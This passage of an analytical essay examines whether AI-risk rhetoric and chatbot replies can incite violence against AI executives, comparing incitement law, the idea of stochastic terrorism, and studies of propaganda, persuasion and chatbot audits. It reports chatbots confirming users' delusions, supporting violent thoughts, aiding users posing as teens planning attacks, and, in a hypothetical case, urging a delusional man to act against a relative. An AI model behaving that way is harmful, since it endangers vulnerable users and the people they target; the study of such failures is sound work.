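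A human who sent the messages in Case C without caring whether the man killed his relative would be more likely to be convicted under *Hamilton* than under American solicitation law, which requires intent. To convict a company, prosecutors would generally have to show that a senior officer took part in the offence, or knew that an employee or agent was committing it and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. A developer could therefore make Hamilton's argument about replies none of its staff had read.

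### The EU directive and a cartoon in the Basque Country

Article 5 of the EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". A person commits this offence by making a message available to the public with the intent to incite terrorism, if the message directly or indirectly advocates terrorism and so causes a danger that someone may commit it. The directive's example of indirect advocacy is glorifying terrorist acts. Denmark and Ireland are not bound by the directive. Britain's section 1 implements a different Article 5, in a Council of Europe convention.

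The directive is narrower than the British Act because recklessness is not enough, and it also requires a real danger. But it sets only a minimum, so member states can punish more speech. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, decides whether they have violated freedom of expression in doing so.

In *Leroy v. France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a cartoon of the attack on the World Trade Center. The cartoonist, Denis Leroy, adapted an advertising slogan for the caption, which said that everyone had dreamed of it and Hamas had done it. A Basque weekly published the drawing on September 13, 2001. French courts fined Leroy €1,500 for complicity in condoning terrorism, although he said he had meant to depict the decline of American imperialism.

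The Strasbourg court upheld the conviction because it found that the cartoonist had gone beyond criticising the United States and had glorified its violent destruction. The judges gave weight to the cartoon's publication two days after the attacks and to the risk of stirring up violence in a region with its own history of terrorism. They also noted that the fine was modest. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case if the same cartoon appeared in a museum catalogue twenty years later.

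By the same reasoning, a joke about firebombing an AI executive would be riskier on April 12, 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. Leroy's cartoon is still an uncomfortable precedent, because the French courts did not have to connect it to any planned attack.

### The Rabat factors and the Rwandan broadcasters

The UN's Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012, is guidance on a treaty provision against incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. AI executives are not a national, racial or religious group, so the plan does not strictly apply to attacks on them. Its six factors are still a useful checklist:

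- Context: whether the society was already tense or violent when the words appeared.
- Speaker: the person's standing with the audience.
- Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- Content and form: how direct and provocative the words were.
- Reach: how public the speech was and how many people it could influence.
- Likelihood: whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action, including how imminent the harm was.

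The speaker factor has no clear equivalent in *Brandenburg*, although an American judge can consider it as context. It weighs more heavily on famous people. Yudkowsky has more influence over people who fear AI than an anonymous forum user does, so he would have more reason to be careful under the Rabat factors. But the speaker is only one factor, and his essay would not satisfy the intent and content factors.

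In the *Media Case*, the Rwanda tribunal had to decide when broadcasters are guilty of their listeners' crimes. It tried two founders of the radio station RTLM and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura* over the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi, and convicted all three in 2003. The appeals judges overturned parts of that judgment in 2007, and their reasoning is a more useful guide than that of the trial judges.

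The judges distinguished direct and public incitement to genocide from instigating genocide. Incitement is complete when a speaker directly and publicly calls for genocide, intending it to happen, even if no killing follows. Instigation requires proof that the words substantially contributed to actual killings. The judges found that some RTLM broadcasts had done so after the genocide began on April 6, 1994, but they did not find this for earlier broadcasts. They reasoned that the longer the gap between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely it is that something else was the real cause. They also held that the earlier broadcasts had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that prosecutors had not proved they were direct calls for genocide.

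RTLM had a large audience and a named enemy, and killings were already under way, but the judges still refused to assume that everything it had broadcast contributed to the deaths. An assessor should be at least as strict in judging whether an essay about AI contributed to an attack three years later.

One of RTLM's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, remained guilty of incitement because he had authority over its journalists and failed to prevent or punish what they broadcast. His case is a poor model for a developer that ignores what its chatbot tells users, because his subordinates were people who had committed the crime themselves, and a chatbot cannot be a subordinate in that sense.

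| Test | Required mental state | Imminence needed? | Does indirect praise count? | Automated speaker covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 1 | Intent or recklessness | No | Yes, if the public would infer that they should copy the act now | No |
| Canada, counselling | Intent, or awareness that the crime is an unjustified and likely result | No | Only if it actively encourages a crime | No |
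| EU, Article 5 | Intent to incite | No, but the message must cause a danger | Yes | No |
| Rabat Plan | Intent | It is part of the likelihood factor | Possibly, depending on context | Not addressed |
| Rwanda tribunal, incitement | Intent to bring about genocide | No | No, though coded language can be a direct call | No |

### Verdicts on Cases A to D

The writer in Case A would not be liable under any of these tests. The writer asks for state enforcement and condemns private violence, and a reasonable reader would not take that as encouragement to attack anyone. The condemnation helps the writer more in Britain than in the United States, because a British court must consider the statement as a whole and has no imminence rule that would end the case early.

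The result changes most in Case B. "AI executives deserve to be killed" is probably protected in the United States, but a British prosecutor would have a credible case. The post is public, a reasonable person could take it as indirect encouragement, and the law requires only that the user was reckless. A Canadian court could find either that the words actively encourage a crime or that they only express approval of one. Under the EU directive, the prosecutor would have to prove intent and a danger, which is hard with one anonymous sentence. The Rabat factors also favour the user, who has no known standing or following.

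None of these tests would make the developer in Case C liable. In Britain, this is because the planned killing is not terrorism, the conversation is private and no human wrote the words. The EU offence also requires a message to the public. Canada's counselling offence covers private conversations and ordinary murder, but prosecutors would still need to identify a guilty person at the company. By contrast, the American incitement test, which is usually the most protective of speech, left open whether the developer was liable.

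In Case D the developer is not guilty either, because giving neutral answers is not encouragement. The attacker may have committed an additional offence in Britain, where it can be a crime merely to possess information that is by its nature of practical use to terrorists.

### Dangerous speech, protest and satire

Prosecutors using the broader tests can stop people whom American prosecutors might have trouble convicting of incitement. In 2018 a British court gave a life sentence to Husnain Rashid, who had used the messaging app Telegram to urge attacks and had posted a photograph of Prince George with the address of his school. He had pleaded guilty to encouraging terrorism and to more serious offences of preparing it. Moreno-Gama's alleged document, like Rashid's material, urges killings and lists targets without giving a date. If Moreno-Gama had published it openly in Britain, section 1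 would probably have covered it. His email to people at his former college is less clear, because a prosecutor would have to show that they counted as members of the public.

These laws have also been used to punish satirists, as Leroy's conviction shows, and speakers at political gatherings. A Spanish court sentenced the Basque politician Tasio Erkizia to a year in prison for a speech at a ceremony honouring a dead leader of the armed group ETA. In 2021, about thirteen years after the speech, the Strasbourg court ruled that Spain had violated his freedom of expression, because he had not called for violence.

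Britain's largest recent dispute over protest concerns the ban on the group Palestine Action. Middle East Eye reports almost 2,000 arrests under terrorism legislation at demonstrations against the ban. Most of those arrested had held signs supporting the group, which is a separate offence from encouraging terrorism. The arrests show how many peaceful people terrorism law can affect once a government applies it to a protest movement, but they are not evidence that police misuse section 1. If a British government banned a group that sabotaged data centres, its peaceful supporters could be in the same position. In *Terrorism and Protests* (2023), Hall argued that terrorism offences should be used to prevent terrorism and not some other harm.

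*UK terror watchdog* (Lownie, 2026) quotes Hall telling a London audience that he was "less tolerant of free speech than perhaps many of you". Yet twenty years after section 1 took effect, he was still requesting evidence on whether encouragement leads to attacks and whether the offence has had a chilling effect. Without better evidence, the case for the British test is strongest for public material that urges attacks on identifiable people, but weak for a single ugly sentence like the one in Case B.

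### Proposals for chatbots in 2026

Neither Canada nor Britain had changed its criminal law on encouragement to cover chatbots by early December 2026. Both governments were working on regulation instead.

Canada's proposal is more developed. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced on June 10, would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of communicating harmful content, including content that incites violence, and to take emergency measures in a crisis. According to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, the crisis measures cover self-harm, suicide and violence. A new commission could penalise companies that failed to comply.

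The Tumbler Ridge shooting is part of the political case for the bill. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or another, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited the shooting before a parliamentary committee, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). The committee was due to consider amendments in the new year.

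Such a duty suits Case C better than any of the criminal tests, because a regulator could ask whether the company had taken sensible precautions without having to show that anyone intended a killing. Its effect on a case like Tumbler Ridge would depend on what counts as a crisis and whether emergency measures include calling the police. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations.

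Britain is at an earlier stage. On December 8 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on making more chatbots protect users from illegal content. If the new duties depend on existing offences, they may not cover Case C because, as Hall said, words that would be criminal from a person may break no law when a chatbot produces them in private.

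## Using the concept of stochastic terrorism

Courts look for a link between a particular speaker and a particular attack. Many people who blame AI-risk rhetoric for violence have a looser link in mind. They think that if millions of people hear that AI companies are about to kill everyone, one of those people will eventually attack someone, although nobody can predict which one. This idea is usually called stochastic terrorism. In a stochastic process, such as the occurrence of earthquakes, single events are random but the overall pattern is not.

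### From insurance to broadcasting

The term "stochastic terrorism" began in insurance. Woo wrote *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002) after the September 11 attacks so that insurers could price terrorism risk much as they price the risk of natural disasters. An analyst can estimate the yearly chance of a given loss from earthquakes in California, even though no one can predict the date of the next large one.

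Woo's "stochastic terrorism model" dealt with the timing of very large attacks. In its simplest version, security is either relaxed or strict, and attacks succeed only when it is relaxed. A successful attack makes security strict, and the terrorists wait for it to lapse. If attacks succeed at a rate U under relaxed security, and strict security lapses at a rate V, the long-run frequency of attacks is UV/(U + V). Suppose terrorists need six months on average to succeed once security is relaxed, and strict security lasts a year. A full cycle then takes 18 months, so there are two attacks every three years. If governments keep security strict for two years, there are two attacks every five years.

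This model does not include an inflammatory speaker. Woo mentions elsewhere in the paper that "public exhortations to jihad" may move people with no history of radical links, but he does not use this in any calculation.

In January 2011, shortly after a gunman in Arizona wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, a pseudonymous blogger called G2Geek gave the term "stochastic terrorism" its current meaning: using mass communications to stir up lone attackers, whose violence is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". On this definition, the stochastic terrorist is the speaker, not the attacker. In *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies* (2014), G2Geek added that the speaker must act deliberately or recklessly.

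The 2014 post illustrates the idea with an invented story. An al-Qaeda spokesperson emails 1,000 followers a link to a video telling each of them to kill someone. Of the 300 who watch it, 30 commit murder. G2Geek then changes the story in stages. The video moves to YouTube and gets 300,000 viewers, its wording becomes vaguer, and finally an American broadcaster replaces the spokesperson and about a dozen murders follow.

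The move to YouTube weakens the evidence that the video caused the murders, though G2Geek thinks it changes nothing substantial except the difficulty of the police work. If one viewer in ten commits murder, the video is the obvious explanation. If one in 10,000 does, we need to compare the viewers with people who never saw it. A dozen murders among a broadcaster's three million listeners is one in 250,000, which may be no higher than the rate among everyone else. G2Geek's definition contains no rates, unlike Woo's model, which contained rates that an insurer could try to estimate.

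The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij used a nearly identical definition in a 2017 book on lone-wolf terrorism. *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove 2024) discusses two of their cases. In 2010, police stopped Byron Williams after a shootout as he was on his way to commit mass murder at the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco. The Fox News host Glenn Beck had attacked Tides on air 29 times in the previous 18 months, and Williams cited Beck as his main source for some of his beliefs about his targets. In 2012, Floyd Corkins, a gay rights activist, attempted a mass shooting at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremist organisations, listed it as an anti-gay group.

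### Originator, amplifier and receiver

*Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset*, by former FBI profiler Amman and forensic psychologist Meloy, describes how stochastic terrorism is supposed to work. It starts with an originator, who may be a charismatic public figure or an organisation that communicates well. The originator portrays a group or a person as a threat, usually to advance a political goal.

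The originator typically avoids talking specifically about violence. Amman and Meloy use the linguistic term "implicature" for a hint that lets listeners supply the meaning themselves. For example, a politician tells a rally that somebody ought to do something about a certain judge. Some supporters hear a call for violence, but if there is an outcry, the politician can say he was talking about the next election.

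Amplifiers, such as news outlets and social media users, then repeat the message, and the repetition gradually dehumanises the target. The receiver, a stranger to the originator, reacts with anger, contempt or disgust, and may add fears of his own. He eventually decides that the target is about to do something catastrophic and that only violence can prevent it. Because he sees the attack as self-defence, he may carry it out even if he has always thought of himself as peaceful.

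Amman and Meloy's historical example is the murder of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, in 1170. King Henry II was furious that Becket had excommunicated bishops who supported the king. He asked his household whether none of the "lazy insignificant persons" he maintained would deliver him from "this turbulent priest". Four knights went to Canterbury to arrest Becket and killed him when he refused to come quietly. Amman and Meloy accept that nobody knows what Henry intended, but they think his speech made the murder much more likely.

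Henry's words are a good example of deniable wording, because he could claim he had only been complaining. But they fit the rest of the model poorly, since he was speaking to men who depended on him and no amplifier had to carry his words to a stranger. A modern prosecutor would probably treat the case as possible solicitation.

### Intent, hindsight and the law

One of Angove's main complaints is that writers on stochastic terrorism disagree about what the speaker must intend, or leave it unclear. G2Geek requires at least recklessness, Hamm and Spaaij take no clear position, and Amman and Meloy require no intent. For Amman and Meloy, the speaker's attitude can range from naivety to a hope that someone will attack. The same label therefore covers a speaker who wants a murder and one who would be horrified by it, although "terrorist" ordinarily suggests someone with a violent purpose.

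Without an intent requirement, people can apply the term to almost any speaker once an attack has happened. If the SPLC was right about the Family Research Council and still counts as a stochastic terrorist, then anyone who accurately calls a group hateful risks the same label. Angove notes that Hamm and Spaaij's wording may also cover people who peacefully boycotted a restaurant chain that Corkins disliked. After a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo in 2022, commentators used the term even though he had cited no particular speaker.

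Amman and Meloy's definition makes hindsight a bigger problem, because the process is complete only when violence has occurred. Someone who works backwards from an attack will nearly always find heated speech about the victim, but will miss the heated speech that nobody acted on.

Angove's remedy is to use the term only if the speech demonised the victim in a false or misleading way. The term would then not apply to the SPLC, if its description was accurate, or to scientists who report the threat that polluting organisations pose to the climate. But somebody has to decide what is false, and Angove concedes that this would be a larger problem if the definition had to guide policy or empirical research.

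The term also has no legal meaning in the United States. G2Geek regretted this and hoped that a broadcaster would one day get a warning after a first attack by a fan and face prosecution after a second. Under such a rule, a stranger's actions could make a speaker a criminal even if the speaker had said nothing new.

Amman and Meloy do not want such a rule. They say the term describes a pattern and is not a legal standard, since a speaker typically lacks the mental state needed to share guilt for a stranger's crime. This is a fair answer to the charge that they invented an offence, but a weaker one to the objection to the name. Calling a speaker a terrorist is an accusation, and few listeners will know that the academic definition requires no intent.

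### Benesch's dangerous speech framework

Susan Benesch, a legal scholar who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, offers a way to assess speech before anyone is hurt. She defines speech as dangerous if it can make its audience more likely to commit or approve of violence against another group. An assessor considers the speaker's influence, the audience's fears and grievances, the message, the social and historical context, and the medium, then makes a judgment rather than calculating a score. These elements overlap with the Rabat factors, but Benesch does not require intent.

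Two warning signs in a message are dehumanising language about a group and claims that the group is a mortal threat to the audience. An anonymous message can still be dangerous if it is inflammatory and the audience is ready to accept it.

| Element | Case A: writer | Case B: forum user | Case C: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Possibly influential | Unknown | Trusted by the user |
| Audience | Broad, with some very frightened readers | Depends on the forum | One delusional man |
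| Message | Fears a technology and condemns private violence | Approves of killing a group of people | Accuses a relative and demands action tonight |
| Context | More tense after the attack on Altman's home | More tense after the attack on Altman's home | Mainly the user's own delusion |
| Medium | Public, so others can answer | Public, so others can answer | Private, so nobody else can answer |

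Case B's message is worse than Case A's, but the speaker in Case A may have more influence and a larger audience. A writer with a big following should therefore take more care over wording than an anonymous user, even though the writer's message is much less dangerous. Case C raises concern on almost every element of Benesch's framework, but she designed it for violence between groups, and Case C concerns a single relative. The chatbot in Case D gives neutral answers that demonise nobody, so neither framework applies to it.

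Unlike Amman and Meloy's approach, Benesch's lets assessors judge speech before an attack. This is an important advantage because they can then find out how often speech they judged dangerous led to no violence. But assessors may disagree, and speech can raise the risk of violence and still leave it very small.

### Warnings about a technology and attacks on its makers

People who warn that AI may kill everyone use several rhetorical devices that Amman and Meloy describe. They present an existential threat, tell readers that they will personally suffer, and often add that time is running out. A health official warning of a lethal virus does all of this too. Amman and Meloy note that these devices are also common in harmless political leadership.

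The warning in Case A does not direct hatred at a person or group. A technology cannot be a victim of terrorism as a person can, and fear of it isn't hatred of anyone. But AI, unlike most viruses, has makers, and a frightened reader can easily turn the fear against them. Whether the warning encourages this depends on what it says about the makers.

Naming an executive does not by itself demonise him. Business reporters do it every day, and critics cannot hold powerful people to account without saying who they are. One critic might write of the head of an AI company, "He is building something that could kill your children, and Congress must stop him." Another might write, "He is going to kill your children, and nobody will stop him." Both name the same man and the same danger, but the second sentence makes him a murderer and implies that lawful action is hopeless, which is close to the belief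 that Amman and Meloy think comes just before an attack. Adding his home address would make the second sentence worse.

Yudkowsky's argument that killing an executive would not stop AI development is a reason against such violence. But Moreno-Gama had said something similar in January, so the argument evidently does not deter everyone who understands it.

Angove's requirement that the speech be false helps with claims about people. A critic of Altman can fairly quote his 2015 post about the danger of AI, but has no evidence for saying that he wants everyone dead. The requirement helps much less with the forecast that AI will probably kill everyone, because people would first have to settle whether the forecast is false. Even if it is, Angove's clearest examples involve falsehoods that are not honest mistakes, while many people who warn about AI plainly believe what they say.

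Serious commentators now name executives in alarming terms. On September 16, Kayyem (2026), a former US homeland security official, wrote a post about Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Her definition of stochastic terrorism is cited by Angove and by Amman and Meloy. She said that the destruction of the human species seemed "imminent and unstoppable", and that there were now tools to "criminally punish those who threaten our right to stay alive". The post combines named targets, an existential threat and urgency, but it also points readers to the courts. If someone attacked one of the three men, a critic could call Kayyem a stochastic terrorist under the definition that requires no intent, which is a good reason to distrust that definition.

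### A chatbot with one listener at a time

G2Geek defined mass communications as media intended for the general public or a definable large audience. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit this definition, and nobody amplifies it. The receiver isn't a stranger either, because he tells the chatbot what he believes and may tell it what he plans. In Case C, the words also aren't especially deniable.

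However, usage has moved away from broadcasting. Popula's *four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) describes a drift towards a broader meaning, whose basic condition is the "public demonization of a person or group". That meaning could cover a campaign on small forums, but only if the demonising is public.

The statistical half of the idea fits chatbots better, because a developer whose model confirms delusions may be able to predict the number of attacks but not the attackers, which resembles Woo's kind of calculation. But the users have no common enemy, since the chatbot might accuse one user's mother and another user's neighbour. People usually call a predictable danger in a product a defect, and "defect" is also a better word than "terrorism" for Case C because it directs attention to what the developer could have fixed.

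A different chatbot could fit the stochastic terrorism model if a developer or a government trained it to tell millions of users privately that the same minority was planning to kill them. The campaign would have a common target and a mass audience, and it would be harder to notice because each conversation was private. An assessor should then look at whoever chose the message.

### Uses of the term

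The concept of stochastic terrorism is most useful to people trying to prevent attacks. If many posts call a company's chief executive a murderer, its security team can guard his home without deciding whether anyone who posted them did wrong. A writer revising a draft can use the concept to check whether the text would leave a frightened reader with an enemy and no lawful way to act.

The concept can also help people watch for potential attackers. Amman and Meloy describe three behaviours that have distinguished terrorist attackers from other people who worried the authorities: preparing an attack, identifying with a warrior role or with past attackers, and believing that violence is the last resort. Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing" executives seems to show the second, and his "close to midnight" post seems to fit the third. These signs are easier to recognise now than they were then,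 and they reached different people, a reporter and a forum moderator.

The term "stochastic terrorism" is of little use for assigning responsibility. It does not establish what a speaker intended or whether the attacker would have acted anyway. Calling Yudkowsky or Altman a stochastic terrorist insults them without providing the evidence that the causal claim still needs. Even the weaker claim that a body of rhetoric raised the risk of violence by somebody is about rates, so supporting it requires comparing people who heard the rhetoric with similar people who did not.

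## Estimating whether words raised the risk of violence

The rate ratio is the rate of violence among people exposed to some speech divided by the rate among similar people not exposed. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten million people hear an alarming message that multiplies their risk of committing an attack by 1.5, while ten million similar people who never heard it would commit one attack a year in total. The rate ratio is then 1.5.

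The listeners will commit 1.5 attacks a year on average, instead of the 1 they would have committed without the message. Over twenty years that makes thirty attacks, ten of them extra. The share of the listeners' attacks due to the message is (R − 1)/R, where R is the rate ratio. Here R is 1.5, so the share is one third. Without other evidence about a particular attack, the odds are two to one that it would have happened anyway.

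So a message can cause ten attacks even if nobody can say that it "more likely than not" caused any particular attack. A plaintiff who relies on statistics alone needs a rate ratio (R) above 2, because only then does (R − 1)/R exceed one half. American courts have used this threshold in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. In 1995, a federal appeals court ruled that families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects needed statistics showing that the drug more than doubled the risk.

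The calculation assumes that the listeners resemble the people they are compared with, and that the assessor knows nothing else about the attacker. A diary or a chat log can greatly change the odds. The calculation also assumes that the message never prevents an attack. Suppose it provokes one attack a year but prevents one every two years by drawing frightened people into lawful campaigning. The total and the rate ratio are both still 1.5, but the message now causes two thirds of the attacks. Finally, the formula misses attacks that the message only brought forward. If a book makes a man attack in 2027 instead of 2030, the long-run count stays the same.

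Changes in the rate of rare events are also hard to detect. Even if researchers knew that the baseline was exactly one attack a year, they would need nearly thirty years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 a year at the usual 5% significance level. The best studies therefore come from places with far more violence.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

RTLM, the station whose founders stood trial in the *Media Case*, broadcast from two transmitters in a hilly country. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the hills as a natural experiment, since a hilltop could block the signal to one village while a nearby village received it clearly. He compared villages within the same commune, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, among other things. Before the genocide, villages with better reception did not differ measurably from the others on the characteristics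 he could check.

He measured violence by the number of people prosecuted in local courts afterwards, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 433,000 for individual violence. In his sample of 1,065 villages, full radio coverage raised prosecutions by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. That is a rate ratio of about 1.6 to 1.7, so by the formula above, the station accounts for roughly 40 percent of participation even in a village with perfect reception.

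The national share is smaller because many villages had poor reception or none. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participation, or 51,000 people, to RTLM. The share is 29% for militia violence, mostly because villages influenced their neighbours. A village had more militia prosecutions when more people within ten kilometres could hear the station, whether or not the village itself could. A study that only compares listeners with non-listeners would miss this effect, because the non-listeners were affected too.

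Radio Rwanda, the government station, broadcast much milder material, and its signal coverage had no detectable effect on prosecutions. This is good evidence that RTLM's content, not radio in general, was responsible. RTLM's effect was also much weaker in places with more primary education, perhaps because people there could read newspapers that disagreed with it.

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier interviewed over 200 perpetrators and attributed a smaller effect to the station. Most told him that radio was not the main reason they joined attacks. He concluded that it influenced some hard-liners, who then recruited other men face to face. This fits Yanagizawa-Drott's finding about neighbouring villages, as he notes himself, but it also means that most participants were persuaded mainly by people who spoke to them in person.

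Gordon Danning objects that radio coverage measures whether people could hear RTLM, not whether they listened. Only about 34% of households in the communes studied owned a radio, according to the 1991 census. Low listening would not bias a comparison based on hills that happened to block the signal, but it would make a 60% effect look suspiciously large. The Radio Rwanda result partly answers his objection. On balance, the study is persuasive evidence that RTLM increased the violence, but the size of the increase is much less certain. The estimate for individual violence, which makes up 85% of the prosecutions, meets only a loose standard of statistical significance.

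Milder speech, such as a warning about AI, could have a ratio above 1.7, even though RTLM called for extermination with government backing, told listeners that nobody would punish them and threatened those who refused. Hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took part in the genocide, and many would have done so without the radio, which limits how high RTLM's ratio could go. Where the baseline of violence is close to zero, a handful of extra attacks can produce a ratio of ten.

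### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied Germany, a peacetime democracy. They tracked how often posts on the far-right AfD's Facebook page mentioned refugees, and asked whether attacks on refugees then rose more in municipalities with heavy Facebook use. They covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018), and accounted for local wealth, support for the far right, the number of refugees and the history of hate crime.

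Attacks did rise more in the heavy-use municipalities. To test whether Facebook was responsible, the two economists examined major internet and Facebook outages, which they found "fully undo" the correlation. The correlation was also weaker when other big news distracted people, and it did not appear for posts unrelated to refugees.

The outages are the best part of the design, because an outage does not change how many racists live in a town. But an outage also stops people from using Facebook to organise, so it cannot show whether posts persuaded people or helped them coordinate. Critics also questioned the measure of Facebook use, which relied on local activity on Nutella's German page. The data also do not show that any particular attacker had read a post. Müller and Schwarz conclude only that social media can help hateful posts lead to violence. Their results do not give a rate ratio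 for readers compared with non-readers.

### The rallies that seemed to triple hate crimes

In 2019 the political scientists Ayal Feinberg, Regina Branton and Valerie Martinez-Ebers wrote that counties that hosted a Trump rally in 2016 had 226 percent more reported hate crimes than comparable counties without one, as quoted in The Advocate's *Hate Crimes Spiked 226% in Counties Where Trump Held Rallies*. That is a rate ratio of 3.26. Taken at face value, it would mean the rallies caused 69 percent of the reported hate crimes in the counties that hosted them, well above the "more likely than not" threshold.

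Two Harvard researchers, Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, rebutted the result in Reason's *No, Trump Rallies Didn't Increase Hate Crimes by 226 Percent*. Politicians hold rallies near where many people live, and places with more people have more crimes of every kind. Orange County in California, with 3.19 million people, had two Trump rallies and five reported hate incidents, while Orange County in Indiana, with fewer than 20,000 people, had no rallies and no reported incidents.

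Once Lilley and Wheaton controlled for county population, the apparent effect of Trump rallies on hate crimes became "statistically indistinguishable from zero", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Media Hyped 'Wrong' Study Linking Trump Rallies To Hate Crimes*. They also ran the original analysis on Hillary Clinton's rallies and found an even larger apparent effect.

The study's outcome measure was also weak. Soave (2019), in *Did Trump's 2016 Rallies Trigger a 226% Increase in Local Hate Crimes?*, pointed out that it counted only anti-Semitic incidents, many of which were not crimes. PolitiFact added that when numbers are small, a 200% difference can mean three hate crimes in one county and one in another.

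The San Francisco area probably has an unusual number of people who have read about extinction from AI, and it also has the offices and homes that someone angry at AI companies would attack. A study that simply counted readers and attacks by county would therefore find a strong link between the two, even if the reading had no effect.

### Violent metaphors and support for violence

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees a message, but researchers cannot run one with murder as the outcome, so they measure attitudes instead. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe gave some people political messages with mild fighting metaphors and others the same messages without them. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. An average over the whole audience could hide an effect like this on the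 few susceptible people, who are the ones that matter when estimating the risk of violence.

However, expressed support for violence is a poor stand-in for violence itself, and surveys have often exaggerated that support. The median earlier estimate was that 18.5% of Americans supported partisan violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and Nall, 2022) reports a median estimate of 2.9%, based on surveys that asked about specific acts and after accounting for inattentive respondents.

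How the target is described also matters. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes a survey that asked people to name the person doing the most harm to America, and found that many would support aggression or even violence against their "most hated actor". This finding is relevant to rhetoric that casts a particular executive as a murderer. Overall support for political violence may be falling, since UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a preprint reporting a decrease in mid-2026. Warnings about AI were prominent that year, but so many other things affect support for violence that the decrease is weak evidence about whether the warnings raised or lowered it.

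Westwood and colleagues also found that careless answers inflate the apparent link between support for violence and its supposed causes. Someone who ticks "agree" for every question will look both frightened of technology and in favour of violence. Careless answers may therefore have inflated the "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" that a 2026 study found among American adults. Even if careful measurement confirms the association, that would not establish that warnings caused the fear, or that the fear caused the support for violence.

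### How far chatbots can persuade

Experiments on chatbots have been much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The models used in these experiments are now well behind the best.

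An experiment on conspiracy theories comes closer to Case C, where a chatbot convinces a man that a relative is plotting against him. Costello and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A version without safeguards was as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it, and the standard version did nearly as well. A later conversation correcting the claims reversed the new beliefs, but a delusional user may never have one or may not respond to it.

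These studies do not measure violence. A participant who changes an answer about tax policy risks nothing, while an attacker risks prison or death and has to overcome a strong inhibition against hurting people. Most people who come to believe a conspiracy theory never attack anyone.

Small average effects can matter for rare behaviour. Suppose that people's inclination to violence follows a bell curve, and that only one person in ten million is inclined enough to attack someone in a given year. The threshold for attacking is then 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a message moves the whole population 0.1 standard deviations towards violence, attacks rise by about 70%, and a shift of 0.13 doubles them. An experiment could easily miss a shift that small.

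The calculation depends entirely on the untested assumption that a message affects everyone equally, including the most violent people. Those people might hardly respond, because they have already made up their minds, or they might respond far more than others, as Kalmoe's results suggest. Persuasion experiments use ordinary volunteers, so they provide almost no information about the most violent people. They show that chatbots can change beliefs, which makes the account in Case C plausible, but no one can use a 3.9-point increase in support for Harris to estimate a number of attacks.

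### Chatbots and users who talk of violence

Audits test what models say to people who seem dangerous. For *Killer Apps* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Eight of the chatbots typically gave some help. The test focused more on practical help than on encouragement, so it is most relevant to cases like the Florida State University shooting.

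In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models in simulated conversations in which a user's delusion grew more dangerous. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and they offered a safety intervention only about a third of the times one was appropriate. In about 40% of the conversations, they never offered one. They did worse when the user only hinted at the danger, as a real user might well do.

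Real conversations are harder to obtain. A 2026 study led by Stanford's Jared Moore examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbots sometimes supported those thoughts. But the researchers looked for people who had been harmed, so we can learn from the logs how such conversations go wrong, but not how often.

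In October 2025, OpenAI published the best-known figures on how often chatbot users show signs of a mental health crisis. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It reported 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. It did not give a comparable figure for users who talk of hurting someone else, which would be the most useful one for estimating the risk of violence.

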